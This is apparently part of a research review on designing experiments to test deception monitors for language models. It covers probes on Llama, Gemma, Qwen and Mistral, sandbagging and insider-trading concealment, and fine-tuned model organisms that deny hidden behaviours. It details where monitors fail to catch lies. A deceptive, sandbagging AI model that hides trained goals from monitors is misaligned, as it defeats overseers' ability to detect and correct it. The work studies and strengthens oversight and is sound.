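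The heredity assumption is also doubtful. *Deep Adaptive Bayesian Screening* (2026) uses a strong version, in which an interaction can be active only if both of its factors have active main effects, and describes this as a modelling assumption. In the castings data, changing G moved the average logged lifetime by only 0.18, compared with 0.92 for F, so applying the rule strictly might have excluded the interaction that explained the results. The rule would probably also miss the interaction between dataset and model for the contest probe, which lost accuracy on Qwen and gained it on Gemma, leaving almost no main effect of the dataset.

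Hierarchy breaks down when a failure requires several conditions at once. Shyamal, Zhang and Uhler (2025), in *Probabilistic Factorial Experimental Design for Combinatorial Interventions*, give a formula that shows why. Let α_T be the extra change that appears only when every factor in a set T is at its new level. The coefficient for any set of factors S in the −1 and +1 coding is then

β_S = Σ α_T / 2^|T|, summed over every T that contains S,

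where |T| is the number of factors in T. Suppose a probe loses 0.25 only when pressured prompts, finance and the broker persona occur together, on either model family. Each coefficient is then −0.25 / 8, and each effect, being twice its coefficient, is −0.0625. This is the size of the main effects of prompt source, domain and persona, of the three two-factor interactions among them and of the three-factor interaction BCD. The highest-order effect is as large as any of the others.

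In the half fraction with D = ABC, only the last cell combines all three conditions, and its model is Qwen. If this cell scores 0.65 and the other seven score 0.90, every estimate in the alias table is −0.0625, including the one for family, although family has no effect. AUROC makes such patterns more likely because a monitor that has lost its signal stays near 0.5. If any one of four changes removes the signal, only the familiar cell scores well, and all 15 effects in the full factorial have the same size.

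Shyamal and colleagues suggest drawing combinations at random instead of fixing a subset. They prove that including each treatment with probability one half is close to optimal, whatever the order of interaction in the model. This avoids an unlucky choice of fraction, but the analysis still assumes that no interaction involves more than a chosen number of factors. The tester must also be able to produce any combination. The method treats each observation separately, so it would suit a monitor's score on one transcript better than AUROC, which needs a group of transcripts.

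### A replicated fraction in machine learning

*Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) used a resolution V fraction to test five published improvements to language models: a gate on the attention layers (G), the Muon optimizer (M), extra normalization (S), layers that send each token to a few small "expert" networks (E), and a hybrid that replaces most attention layers with a recurrent memory (H). The study is about training, not monitoring, but it tests in practice the assumptions behind a fraction.

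The defining relation was I = GMSEH, which selects 16 of the 32 configurations. Sengupta trained each of the 16 with two random seeds, for 32 runs of about 300 million tokens each. The models had about 51.5 million active parameters. The outcome was validation loss, a measure of error in predicting the next token, so negative effects are improvements.

| Effect | Alias | Mean change in loss |
|---|---|---|
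| Experts (E) | GMSH | −0.0983 |
| Muon (M) | GSEH | −0.0506 |
| Hybrid (H) | GMSE | −0.0365 |
| Normalization (S) | GMEH | −0.0194 |
| Gate (G) | MSEH | +0.0018 |
| Muon × hybrid | GSE | +0.0122 |
| Gate × Muon | SEH | +0.0116 |
| Normalization × experts | GMH | −0.0111 |

The table includes the three largest of the ten two-factor interactions. The results were highly repeatable, with a correlation between the seeds of 0.996 across all 15 effects and 0.94 across the interactions alone. Hierarchy held fairly well, since the largest interaction was smaller than four of the five main effects. Sparsity did not hold as well, because ten of the 15 effects (four main effects and six interactions) exceeded Sengupta's margin for noise, ±0.0043.

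A single seed leaves no spare observations for estimating noise, so Sengupta first used Lenth's method, which infers the noise from the spread of the effects by assuming that most are inactive. That assumption failed, and the method gave a standard deviation of about 0.020 per run, whereas repeated runs gave 0.0036. With the inflated estimate, only the effects of experts, Muon and the hybrid could be distinguished from noise. A tester who applied Lenth's method to one set of monitor scores could likewise dismiss real interactions as noise.

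Repeating the runs did not separate the aliased effects. The estimate for Muon × hybrid still included the interaction of gate, normalization and experts, and Sengupta notes that an estimate could be small because two large effects of opposite sign nearly cancel.

The gate provides a way to check whether high-order interactions were negligible. Added alone to a baseline with none of the five changes, it lowered the loss by 0.019 on the first seed. That baseline was not among the 16 selected configurations, but the estimates from the fraction can predict the gate's effect there. With the other four changes switched off, the predicted effect is the gate's main effect minus its four two-factor interactions. On the first seed this is

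0.0021 − (0.0108 − 0.0063 − 0.0073 + 0.0042) = +0.0007.

The prediction is almost no change, so it misses the observed result by about 0.020. If the errors in different runs are independent, this gap has a standard error of about 0.005, based on the noise estimate from the repeated runs. Unless the baseline run was unusual, interactions among three or more changes must have mattered, and their combined effect at the baseline was about as large as the average gain from extra normalization. A tester with monitor scores for a 16-cell fraction can make the same check by running one omitted cell and comparing its score with the prediction.

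## Deception monitors tested within one model: prompts, domains and personas

Researchers usually train a deception monitor on one dataset and test it on whichever others are available, rather than choosing combinations of model, prompt source, task domain and persona in advance. If they use only one model, model family can't explain a difference in score, but prompt source, task domain and persona usually still change together.

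### From instructed lies to insider trading

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used two training sets for their probes on Llama-3.3-70B. One pairs simple true facts with an instruction to be honest or to be dishonest. The probe skips the last five tokens of each fact, where the statement turns out to be true or false, so it has to learn from the instruction's effect on the model's activations. The other set consists of short role-playing scenarios in which a character has a reason to tell the truth or to deceive.

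The researchers then tested settings in which the same model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on safety evaluations. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999. The insider trading test differed from the instructed facts in subject, format, length and persona, and nobody told the model to lie. The model also wrote the test replies, whereas the researchers had supplied the training facts. Together, these changes did little harm to performance on Llama, although a gain from one change could have offset a loss from another.

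The recall of 95–99% at a 1% false-positive rate is weaker evidence than the AUROCs, which compare deceptive replies with honest ones. The researchers set the threshold on ordinary chats unrelated to deception, so the recall figure compares deceptive replies from one prompt source with benign replies from another. A probe that partly detected high-pressure scenarios would do well on this measure.

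The same recipe did much worse in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, which applied it to Gemma 2 9B on ten datasets and got an average score of 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a game that explicitly asks the model to lie, 0.518 on sandbagging and 0.374 on a set of MASK questions whose answers the model knew. The poor sandbagging score can't be attributed to the change of model alone, because Gemma wrote its own replies and so the text changed too. The differences between datasets within Gemma are easier to interpret. The model and probe stayed the same, so the range of 0.61 must come from the datasets, each of which combines a prompt source, a domain and a set of personas.

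Two of Yoo and Skapars's three test sets also share a domain, since both come from the same insider-trading scenario. Their role-playing probe scored 0.874 on one and 0.706 on the other. The subject of the transcript can't explain this difference, but the stage of the conversation and the form of the reply might.

An independent researcher tested a fuller set of transfers between datasets, using responses released by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The researcher ran the same text through five smaller Llama and Gemma models and trained a probe on each of three datasets (role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging). The probes' average AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.91 on new examples from the training dataset, but 0.468 across the 30 transfers to a different dataset. On all five models, probes trained on role-playing usually scored honest replies in the sandbagging dataset as more deceptive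 than deceptive ones, with AUROCs from 0.157 to 0.273. This reversal probably comes from the datasets rather than any one model, because it appeared in both model families on the same text.

The size of the reversal also depends on how the probe is built. For the same move from role-playing to sandbagging on the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, Yoo and Skapars got 0.606 and the independent test gave 0.157. The two tests read different layers and scaled the activations differently, which may account for much of the 0.45 gap. That gap is larger than most of the effects attributed to the data in either test.

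In a follow-up, the researcher tested whether response format caused the reversal, since the role-playing replies are free dialogue and the sandbagging replies are multiple-choice answers. The researcher replaced each sandbagging reply with a fixed sentence stating the chosen answer, then tested both versions with each pooling rule, which determines which tokens' activations the probe averages.

| Tokens averaged | Original reply | Fixed sentence | Change |
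|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reply | 0.221 | 0.428 | +0.207 |
| Last four tokens | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.192 |

The main effect of the format, which is the average of the two changes, is less than +0.01. A tester who reported only that average would conclude that format doesn't matter, although it moved the score by about 0.2 in each row, in opposite directions. The difference between the changes is 0.40, with a 95% interval from 0.35 to 0.45.

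Even this comparison changes more than format, because the fixed sentence removes the model's reasoning and makes the reply much shorter. In the sandbagging data, the labels also correlated with the question set. A predictor given only the question set each item came from scored 0.946, so some of the probe's behavior may reflect differences between question sets.

### Instructed and spontaneous deception

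*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) tried to vary only how the lie was elicited, which is one part of prompt source. All the data came from one 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Every system prompt described a scenario and stated a true fact, and the user then asked a related question. In the instructed set, the prompt ordered the model to be honest or deceptive, while in the spontaneous set, the scenario gave it an incentive to deceive but no order.

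| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed | Instructed | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Instructed | Spontaneous | 0.918 | 0.893 |
| Spontaneous | Spontaneous | 0.981 | 0.934 |
| Spontaneous | Instructed | 0.999 | 0.980 |

The probe trained on instructed deception scores 0.082 lower when tested on spontaneous deception. Of this drop, 0.019 arises because spontaneous deception is harder to detect, since even a probe trained on it reaches only 0.981. The remaining 0.063 comes from the mismatch between training and test data. The probe trained on spontaneous deception scores higher on instructed deception than on its own data, but only because instructed deception is easier to detect. Comparing a transferred probe with one trained on the target data, as well as with its own earlier score, separates the difficulty of the target from the loss caused by transfer.

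A probe that detected only the instruction could score 1.000 on the instructed set, but the spontaneous prompts contain no such instruction. The 0.918 score is therefore good evidence that the two settings share some signal. Luikham also compared the directions in activation space that separate deceptive from honest replies in each setting. Their cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones) was about 0.5 for fabrication and 0.4 for omission, compared with 0.01 by chance.

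The cause of the remaining 0.063 is less clear. The labels in the instructed set came from the instruction, while GPT-4.1 Mini judged the spontaneous replies, so the labeling method changed along with the elicitation. Luikham suggests that the noisier labels may even have helped the spontaneous probe by making it rely less on features of its own setting. The token position changed too, since the instructed probe's best result came from training it on the last token of the prompt and testing it on the reply.

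Transfer was much worse when the probes had to identify the type of deception. A probe trained on instructed replies correctly identified 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions, while one trained on spontaneous replies correctly identified 100% of instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed omissions. A monitor can therefore transfer well at detecting deception in general and still be unreliable at identifying its type.

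Luikham's results are more encouraging than those in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, where the detectors flagged only 9% of a small Llama model's spontaneous lies and 2% of a large one's. That paper describes the missed lies as subtle, whereas Luikham's scenarios may produce more obvious deception because they state the truth outright and give the model a reason to hide it. "Spontaneous" is therefore too broad to be a single level of a factor, because the result depends on how a tester gets the model to deceive without asking it to.

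The basis for labeling an answer deceptive can differ between datasets. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) uses two deception test sets with one 8-billion-parameter Llama model. In AI Liar (27 scenarios), the honest and deceptive examples contain the same question and answer, and only the background in the system prompt makes the answer deceptive. In Roleplaying (371 scenarios), the background and question stay the same and the answer changes.

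Each AI Liar pair keeps the reply fixed and changes the system prompt, so any text monitor that saw only the questions and answers would score exactly 0.5. On Roleplaying, such a monitor could do well by recognizing false answers. Bajwa and Poesio train their deception probes on pairs of the AI Liar kind. If one of these probes did worse on Roleplaying, the cause could be the new scenarios or the new basis for the label.

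### Twelve settings for lying

Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 labeled examples from eight model families in their 12 settings. Most of their evidence on transfer comes from one family, Gemma 3, whose models they fine-tuned to read a transcript and judge whether it contained a lie. Their AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training but reached only 0.70–0.75 on the others.

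Each type of lie came with its own prompts, format, subject and, often, persona, so the gap of 0.20 to 0.25 measures the combined effect of all these changes. The gap isn't due to a change of model family or to too little training. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and further training did not close the gap.

Detectors trained on one form of sycophancy worked reasonably well on others, but those trained on factual lies did not transfer to role-play. Detectors trained on other types of deception almost entirely failed to detect sandbagging. One exception, trained on models that denied being able to handle ASCII art (pictures made of text characters), also worked on models that deliberately played chess badly.

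Hopkins and colleagues suggest that this detector learned something about feigned inability. However, the chess prompts include a board drawn in text characters, so the two settings may share a format as well as a kind of lie. Across all the settings, surface similarity predicted transfer better than the researchers' categories of lying did. Testing the detector on chess puzzles with no drawn board would show whether it depended on the format.

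The settings also differed in how often the models lied. Sandbagging prompts produced lies more than 76% of the time in every model tested, while the rate for sycophancy stayed below about 32%. Hopkins and colleagues balanced lies and honest answers in their training data. If they balanced only the pooled data and not each setting, a detector could still improve its accuracy by recognizing the setting.

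Suppose the data contain equal numbers of transcripts from a setting with 76% lies and one with 32%. The sandbagging setting then supplies 70% of all the lies and 26% of the honest answers. A detector that recognized only the setting would have an AUROC of

(1 + 0.70 − 0.26) / 2 = 0.72.

Balancing the pooled data would not change these shares. The advantage would disappear on new settings, which would look like a failure to generalize.

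Unreliable labels are another possible cause. A GPT-5 review changed about a quarter of the labels overall and 46% of those for self-sycophancy, in which a model favors statements presented as its own. The labels used to train or test detectors are noisier for self-sycophancy than for sandbagging, so comparisons between settings also reflect differences in label quality.

Hopkins and colleagues also point out that a detector that asks the model about itself may be unable to detect some of the lies. In one setting, the model chose a wrong option because it had a star beside it, then gave a reason that didn't mention the star. The model may have no access to the real cause of its choice. If so, more varied training data would not teach it to report that cause, although another model could still notice the star in the transcript.

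### Domain, response generation and style

*Rift* comes closest to changing the task domain alone. It uses 12 facts from each of geography, science and history, with the same template for eliciting lies and honest answers. Its probes transferred perfectly between all three subjects on a small Qwen model, although perfect scores could hide a small effect of domain. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, changing the facts used for training also had little effect on the probes.

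In *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation*, Kirch, Dower and colleagues (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They trained probes for eight behaviors, including deception and sycophancy, and varied both the domain of the training data and the method of generating the responses. The generation method mattered more for some behaviors than others. Changing the domain generally reduced probe performance more than changing the generation method did, and the drop was largest for deception. They recommend off-policy data from the target domain over on-policy data from a different one.

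The results are compatible if "domain" means different things in different tests. In *Rift*, it means the subject of a fact. In most transfer tests, a new domain comes with a new dataset, which also changes the prompts, the formats and the ways of eliciting the behavior. These changes, rather than the new subject, could cause a large domain effect.

The recommendation of Kirch and colleagues also rests on a comparison between two cells.

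| Training responses | Same domain | Different domain |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy | Starting point | Loss from domain |
| Off-policy | Loss from generation | Loss from both |

Comparing the two single losses is enough to choose between the two kinds of imperfect data. Testing whether the factors interact also requires the bottom-right cell, to see whether its combined loss equals the sum of the other two. A developer who has only off-policy data from another domain needs to know this combined loss. It could be much larger than the sum if, for example, the probe learns a writing style from off-policy text and that style is also common in the new domain.

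*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) tests how style affects probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes scored at least 0.998 on clean data, but their scores fell sharply under eight changes of style. Adding varied styles to the training data raised the average score on styles absent from that data to between 0.979 and 0.983. The improvement appeared at both 4 and 27 billion parameters.

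This is stronger evidence about the cause than another failed transfer would be, because performance recovered when the training data changed and the models and behavior stayed the same. At least for style, the probes failed because their training data were too uniform. The paper also concludes that probes on larger models appeared more fragile because of their training data, not model size.

The recovery doesn't automatically extend to other changes. The same paper reports that transfer between domains failed, and attributes this to how the activations are arranged, not to a poor choice of layer. Hopkins and colleagues combined different lie datasets, but this didn't improve transfer. A monitor may learn different things from restyled replies than from an additional lie dataset, because restyling leaves the deception largely the same, while adding a dataset changes the deception, the prompts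 and the labels at once.

### Why persona axes don't measure a persona effect

Mahadik and Skapars use personas to build probes. They average the activations of a small Llama model as it answers questions in each role, then find the directions along which these averages differ most. The leading direction separates deceptive roles, such as a spin doctor, from honest ones, such as a fact checker. The researchers project other datasets onto the top three directions and train ordinary probes on the resulting three numbers.

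They trained these probes on one dataset and tested them on another, using five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets. For most pairs, the persona-based probes transferred better than probes trained on the full activations. This result is useful for building monitors, but it doesn't measure how much a new persona would lower a monitor's score, because the personas define the probes' directions and the ten test sets differ in prompts, subjects, formats and roles all at once.

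The responses used to build the directions can't be used to measure a persona effect either, even though every role answered the same questions, because each response is labeled honest or deceptive according to its role. Replacing the fact checker with the spin doctor changes the persona and also turns an honest example into a deceptive one. To measure a persona effect, a tester would need both honest and deceptive answers from each role, and would then compare the monitor's AUROC between roles.

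Some of the test sets are also small. The AI Liar test set has 40 examples, and the splits are balanced. For a probe at chance with 20 examples of each kind, the standard error of AUROC is

√(41 / (12 × 20 × 20)) = 0.09.

The smallest test set has 22 examples, which gives a standard error of 0.13. The pattern across many pairs is more reliable than the improvement on any single pair.

Von Klinski and colleagues come closer to isolating persona by using the same persona prompt for both the true and the false answer. The table gives results for four of their probes on Llama-3.3-70B. In the first column of scores, the true answers come from the default assistant and the false ones from a persona. The last column comes from a separate test in which the false answer follows a formatting instruction and the true answer doesn't. For example, the prompt requires square brackets, and the choices are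 a correct sum in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets.

| Training data | Different prompts | Same persona prompt | Formatting test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts after honest or dishonest instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Role-playing scenarios | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.393 |
| True and false statements | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| The same, plus answers that defy instructions | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

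The top two rows are reconstructions of the probes by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Their scores are 0.079 apart when the prompts differ and 0.381 apart under the same persona prompt. The probe trained on instructions loses nearly all its ability to tell truth from falsehood, even though the model and the answers have not changed.

The main effect of persona would be the difference between the second column and the score on the same pairs of answers under the default assistant prompt. The difference between the first and second columns doesn't isolate this effect, because the prompt changes only for the true answers. With the changed prompt, those answers are both unlikely and contrary to the role, whereas in the original data the true answer was the likelier text in 83% of pairs.

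The bottom two rows show more about the effect of training data. The last probe was trained on the same kinds of statement as the one above it, plus a third subject and examples in which the system prompt orders a wrong answer. The training data contain both the right and the wrong answer to each of these questions, so obeying the prompt no longer correlates with telling the truth. The score under the same persona prompt rises from 0.885 to 0.976, and the score on the formatting test from 0.105 to 1.000. The perfect score is unsurprising, since von Klinski and colleagues designed the training data to remove this cue. The gain on personas is stronger evidence because no persona appeared in training.

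### Many kinds of deception, or narrow training data?

These failures have two competing explanations. One is that different kinds of deception leave different traces in a model. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* argues for this and concludes that developers should build a separate probe for each kind they care about. The other is that the kinds have enough in common for one probe to work, but training on a narrow dataset teaches the probe irrelevant features. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* explains its style failures this way.

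The case for heterogeneity starts with 16 probes, each trained with instructions for one kind of deception, such as evasion or bluffing. The standard probe averaged 0.689 across the ten datasets, and the best single alternative averaged 0.721. Choosing the best specialized probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797.

Some of that last gain comes from selection. If all the probes were equally good but noisy, picking the top scorer on each dataset would still raise the average. The paper checks this by choosing the top probe on half of a dataset and ranking all the probes on the other half. The chosen probe ranked first again 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance, so the differences between probes on a dataset are partly real. But a probe's advantage on one dataset could come from the dataset's format or personas as easily as from its kind of deception.

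In a further experiment, the researchers reduced that problem by generating artificial test data for all 16 kinds with a common procedure, which keeps the prompt source more nearly constant. The matching probe ranked among the top three for eight of the 16 kinds, compared with three expected by chance, and it beat the standard probe for 12. This supports some specialization. However, many of the other probes also did well on several kinds, and the researchers accept that the probes partly detect a shared intention to deceive. The probes may also have been detecting the request itself, because the prompts asked the model for the behavior being tested.

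The paper's analysis of 2,000 probes, which found the large effect of training instructions described earlier, adds less to the argument than it seems to. The effect was about as large on Llama-3.3-70B, where instructions explained 71.0% of the variation in performance. But these percentages measure the effect of how the researchers trained the probes, not of changes in the test data. They also depend on the options compared. The candidate instructions ranged from lying outright to telling a joke, whereas the alternative training sets were all collections of facts. If the training sets had been more varied, the choice among them might have explained more of the variation.

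Yoo and Skapars offer evidence that narrow training limits transfer. They broke the role-playing activations into 100 principal components, the directions along which the data vary most, and searched for a small set that would transfer. With between 8 and 15 components, a probe whose weights still came only from role-playing data scored 0.22 higher on one insider-trading set and 0.23 higher on sandbagging. The components with the heaviest weights in the original probe transferred no better than the full activations. The role-playing data therefore contained a useful signal, which the original probe had mixed with features of the scenarios.

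But the search used labeled examples from each target dataset and chose a different set of components for each. Only five components appeared in more than one set. This resembles choosing the best specialized probe for each dataset, so it doesn't show whether one probe could work on all of them. When a language model chose 19 components from descriptions, without target data, the score rose from 0.706 to 0.881 on the insider-trading set but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging.

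Training a probe on more varied deception doesn't always improve it. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) trained probes on fabrications, exaggerations or omissions alone and on a mixture of them. No type was consistently best across test datasets and layers, and the mixture sometimes seemed to blur the signal. This result fits the view that deception is heterogeneous, but it also fits the view that the mixture's prompts were still too uniform.

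Both explanations are probably partly right. Luikham's results suggest a shared signal plus features specific to each setting, and the artificial test data suggest the same. To measure how much each explanation contributes, a tester would have to cross the kind of deception with the prompt source on a single model.

One such design combines four kinds of deception (fabrication, omission, exaggeration and denial of knowledge) with four prompt sources (multiple-choice questions, single replies, long conversations and reports on completed tasks), which gives 16 combinations. The tester trains a probe on the nine combinations of three kinds and three sources, then tests it on the other seven. Every combination needs honest and deceptive replies to matched prompts, and the labeling method must be the same for all of them.

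| Test cells | Prediction if deception is heterogeneous | Prediction if training data are narrow |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kind, new source (3 cells) | Small loss | Large loss, which shrinks with more training sources |
| New kind, familiar source (3 cells) | Large loss, which remains with more training sources | Small loss |
| New kind, new source (1 cell) | Large loss | Large loss |

The tester should repeat this with each kind and each source left out in turn, because one of them may be harder than the rest. To check whether variety helps, the tester can train more probes, some on one source and some on two, keeping the total number of examples the same so that any gain isn't due to more data.

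The design should also include specialized probes, each trained on one kind of deception, using the same three sources and as many examples as the general probe. If the specialized probes do clearly better on their own kind of deception in the fourth source, developers have a reason to maintain several probes. If the general probe matches them, its earlier failures probably came from narrow data.

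Existing tests cover only parts of this table. The style changes in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* resemble the top row. Probes performed much worse under these changes but recovered with more varied training, as the narrow-data explanation predicts. The artificial data in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* resemble the middle row and give some support to the heterogeneity explanation. The held-out lies of Hopkins and colleagues belong in the bottom row, where both explanations predict a drop in performance.

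## Deception monitors tested across models: family, size and trained lying

A test on one model can't show whether a monitor would work on another. Liars' Bench, which Kretschmar and colleagues released in 2025, contains responses from Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B, Mistral Small 24B and Gemma 3 27B. According to *The Geometry of Lies*, it has 72,863 lies and honest responses in seven datasets. The benchmark classifies these datasets by the model's reason for lying and by the belief that the lie contradicts.

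| Dataset | Why the model lies | What it lies about | Which models lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | The prompt tells it to | Facts | Original |
| Convincing game | The prompt tells it to convince the user | Itself, such as whether it is human | Original |
| Insider trading | It has something to hide | Its own actions | Original |
| Harm-pressure choice | The right answer might help someone cause harm | Facts about hazardous subjects | Original |
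| Harm-pressure knowledge report | The same | Whether it knows the answer | Original |
| Gender secret | Fine-tuning taught it to keep a secret | The user's gender | Fine-tuned only |
| Soft trigger | Fine-tuning taught it to respond to certain phrases | Answers to yes-or-no questions | Fine-tuned only |

Llama has all five datasets that use original models, but coverage of the other three models is incomplete. Sources disagree about the fine-tuned models. *The Geometry of Lies* finds a gender-secret model only for Llama and Mistral, whereas a survey by Cooney and colleagues lists one for each of the four.

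Four of the datasets nearly cross two reasons for lying (instruction and harm) with two kinds of belief (about facts and about the model itself). *Beyond Liars' Bench* reports a linear probe's AUROC on Mistral for three of these four combinations, at two depths in the model.

| Depth of layer | Convincing game | Harm-pressure choice | Harm-pressure knowledge report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
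| 66% | 0.84 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

Under harm pressure, moving from lies about facts to lies about the model's own knowledge lowers the probe's score by 0.50 at the shallower layer. The drop is only 0.18 at the deeper layer, where the probe already ranks honest choices above lies on the factual dataset. When the lie concerns the model itself, moving from an instruction to harm pressure lowers the score by 0.62 or 0.71. A score for instructed lies about facts would show whether the two changes interact. Even with that score, the two harm-pressure datasets would still differ in format as well as in the belief being tested, because the model picks an option in one and states whether it knows the answer in the other.

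The knowledge reports are the hardest part of the benchmark. The benchmark's own probe scored 0.12 on them for Llama, and its judge, the best detector overall, couldn't detect these lies because they depend on what the model knows. A simple rule that flags every denial of knowledge scores 0.916 on Llama, since 125 of the 139 lies are denials. *The Geometry of Lies* removed this cue by comparing lies with honest denials that had the same wording. With the cue removed, none of its three main persona-based probes beat random directions on Llama or Qwen, but one did on Mistral.

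*Beyond Liars' Bench* also tested a linear probe on Gemma 2 27B, at about the same depth as in Mistral's second row. It scored 0.67, 0.48 and 0.35 on the same three datasets. Comparing these scores with Mistral's doesn't isolate the effect of model family, because Gemma 2 isn't one of the benchmark's four models and so processed text that other models wrote, and because its probe was trained on a broader mixture of lies.

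Some cells also have worse labels than others. Cooney and colleagues had a model without the usual refusal training check Llama's harm-pressure choices. It disputed the reference answer for 13% of the examples labeled honest and 34% of those labeled lies. If all the disputed lies were really honest answers and every other label were right, a perfect detector would score only

0.66 + 0.34 / 2 = 0.83.

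Poor labels may help explain why even a probe trained on this dataset reached only 0.75–0.82 on Mistral, compared with at least 0.94 on the paper's other three datasets.

### Four detectors on 31 models

Cooney and colleagues tested many more models, but on one dataset. Their 31 models ranged from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They paired each trivia question that a model could answer with a system prompt that encouraged honesty and another that induced a lie through pressure, role-play or a direct order. They used 64 prompts of each kind, and half of the lying prompts also told the model to maintain the lie if challenged.

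They compared four detectors:

- The judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, read the reply and any chain of thought, but not the system prompt.
- The Apollo probe followed the instructed-facts recipe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.
- The did-you-lie probe read the model's activations as it answered yes or no to a question about whether it had just lied.
- The unrelated-questions classifier asked 50 yes-or-no questions that had nothing to do with the lie, and used the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no".

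Cooney and colleagues refitted the last three for each model and set their thresholds to flag 1% of ordinary replies. All four detectors tended to do better on models that scored higher on a capability index from the company Artificial Analysis. The rank correlations between balanced accuracy and capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 would mean that balanced accuracy was always higher on the more capable model.

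More capable models also tend to be larger and newer and to have had different post-training, so we can't tell from these correlations which property matters. The published scores allow a small crossed comparison of size and release, because two Qwen releases each include a 4-billion-parameter model and one with about 30 billion.

| Detector | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 32B | Qwen3.5 4B | Qwen3.5 27B | Effect of size | Effect of release |
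|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.97 | +0.060 | +0.060 |
| Apollo probe | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.95 | +0.080 | +0.230 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.93 | +0.095 | +0.155 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.76 | −0.005 | +0.025 |

For both probes, the newer release matters more than a roughly sevenfold increase in size. The Apollo probe does better on the smaller Qwen3.5 model than on a Qwen3 model eight times as large. But each cell contains only one model, and individual models vary a lot. The Apollo probe scores 0.87 on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but 0.74 on the 32-billion-parameter one, although the two have the same capability score. On two mixture-of-experts models of about the same size, Qwen3 30B and Qwen3.5 35B, the newer release adds only 0.02. The comparison therefore gives reason to doubt that size drives the trend,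 but it measures the effect of release poorly.

A new release also changes the architecture, the training data and the post-training together. To isolate post-training, a tester would need several assistants made from the same pretrained model.

Model family affects probe scores even among models of similar capability. The did-you-lie probe scores 0.73 on Kimi K2.6 and 0.89 on GLM 5.1, whose capability scores are 54 and 51. Within a family, the effect of size can depend on the detector. In the Gemma 4 family, the Apollo probe's score rises from 0.79 on the smallest model to 0.95 on the largest, while the did-you-lie probe's score falls from 0.76 to 0.68.

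A simpler explanation for part of the judge's trend is that three of the least capable models, Llama 3.3 and the two Gemma 3 models, don't write a separate chain of thought, so the judge had only their replies to go on. It scores between 0.53 and 0.60 on those three and at least 0.74 on every other model in the analysis.

Hollinsworth and colleagues provide a better test of size because they compared models within one release, Qwen3.5. They asked politically sensitive questions that models developed in China are known to answer falsely. Their four probes scored between 0.61 and 0.80 on the 2-billion-parameter model and at least 0.98 on models with 9 billion or more. Size seems to matter mainly for small models, at least on this task. However, each model wrote its own answers, so the smallest model's false statements may also have been harder to recognize.

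### Lies instilled by training

Prompted lies are easy to collect, but a model that has acquired a hidden goal in training may lie without being prompted to. To study this, Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms covering seven hidden behaviors. Some make up citations on AI safety, others deliberately do badly at mathematics in English, and others secretly assume the user is a particular gender.

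The researchers described each behavior in a system prompt and collected the model's responses to about 2,000 questions, mixed with ordinary trivia. After GPT-5.5 made small corrections to the responses, the researchers removed the system prompt and fine-tuned the model on the corrected versions. The resulting organisms deny the behavior when asked about it directly, and these denials are compared with honest answers to control questions. For example, a gender organism denies knowing the user's gender but answers honestly when asked whether it knows the user's age.

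For the three detectors that don't read the chain of thought, median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 on prompted lies to 0.50–0.65 on the organisms. The judge still scored 0.82. The two tests differed in their questions and in what the models lied about, as well as in the models' training. Cooney and colleagues therefore also gave the gender organisms' system prompts to the original Qwen3.5 27B, without fine-tuning it.

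| Detector | Trivia lies, prompted | Gender denials, prompted | All organisms, trained (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 0.97 | 0.86–0.90 | 0.82 |
| Apollo probe | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.50 |

The first two columns come from the same model weights. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier dropped to chance on gender denials before any fine-tuning, so the behavior or its prompts must have caused that loss. Because both detectors were already at chance, their results can't show whether fine-tuning would also harm them. The did-you-lie probe still worked on the prompted denials, so Cooney and colleagues attribute its later drop to fine-tuning.

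That conclusion is reasonable for the gender organisms, but the effect may be modest. The did-you-lie probe had an AUROC of 0.90–0.93 on prompted gender denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues estimated from a chart by Cooney and colleagues that its AUROC was about 0.83 on the trained gender organisms and 0.74 on the mathematics organisms. Only the gender behavior has a prompted version, so the lower scores on the other behaviors could come from the behaviors themselves.

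The Apollo and did-you-lie probes have the same median AUROC across the organisms, 0.75, so the gap in their balanced accuracy comes from a badly placed threshold on the Apollo probe.

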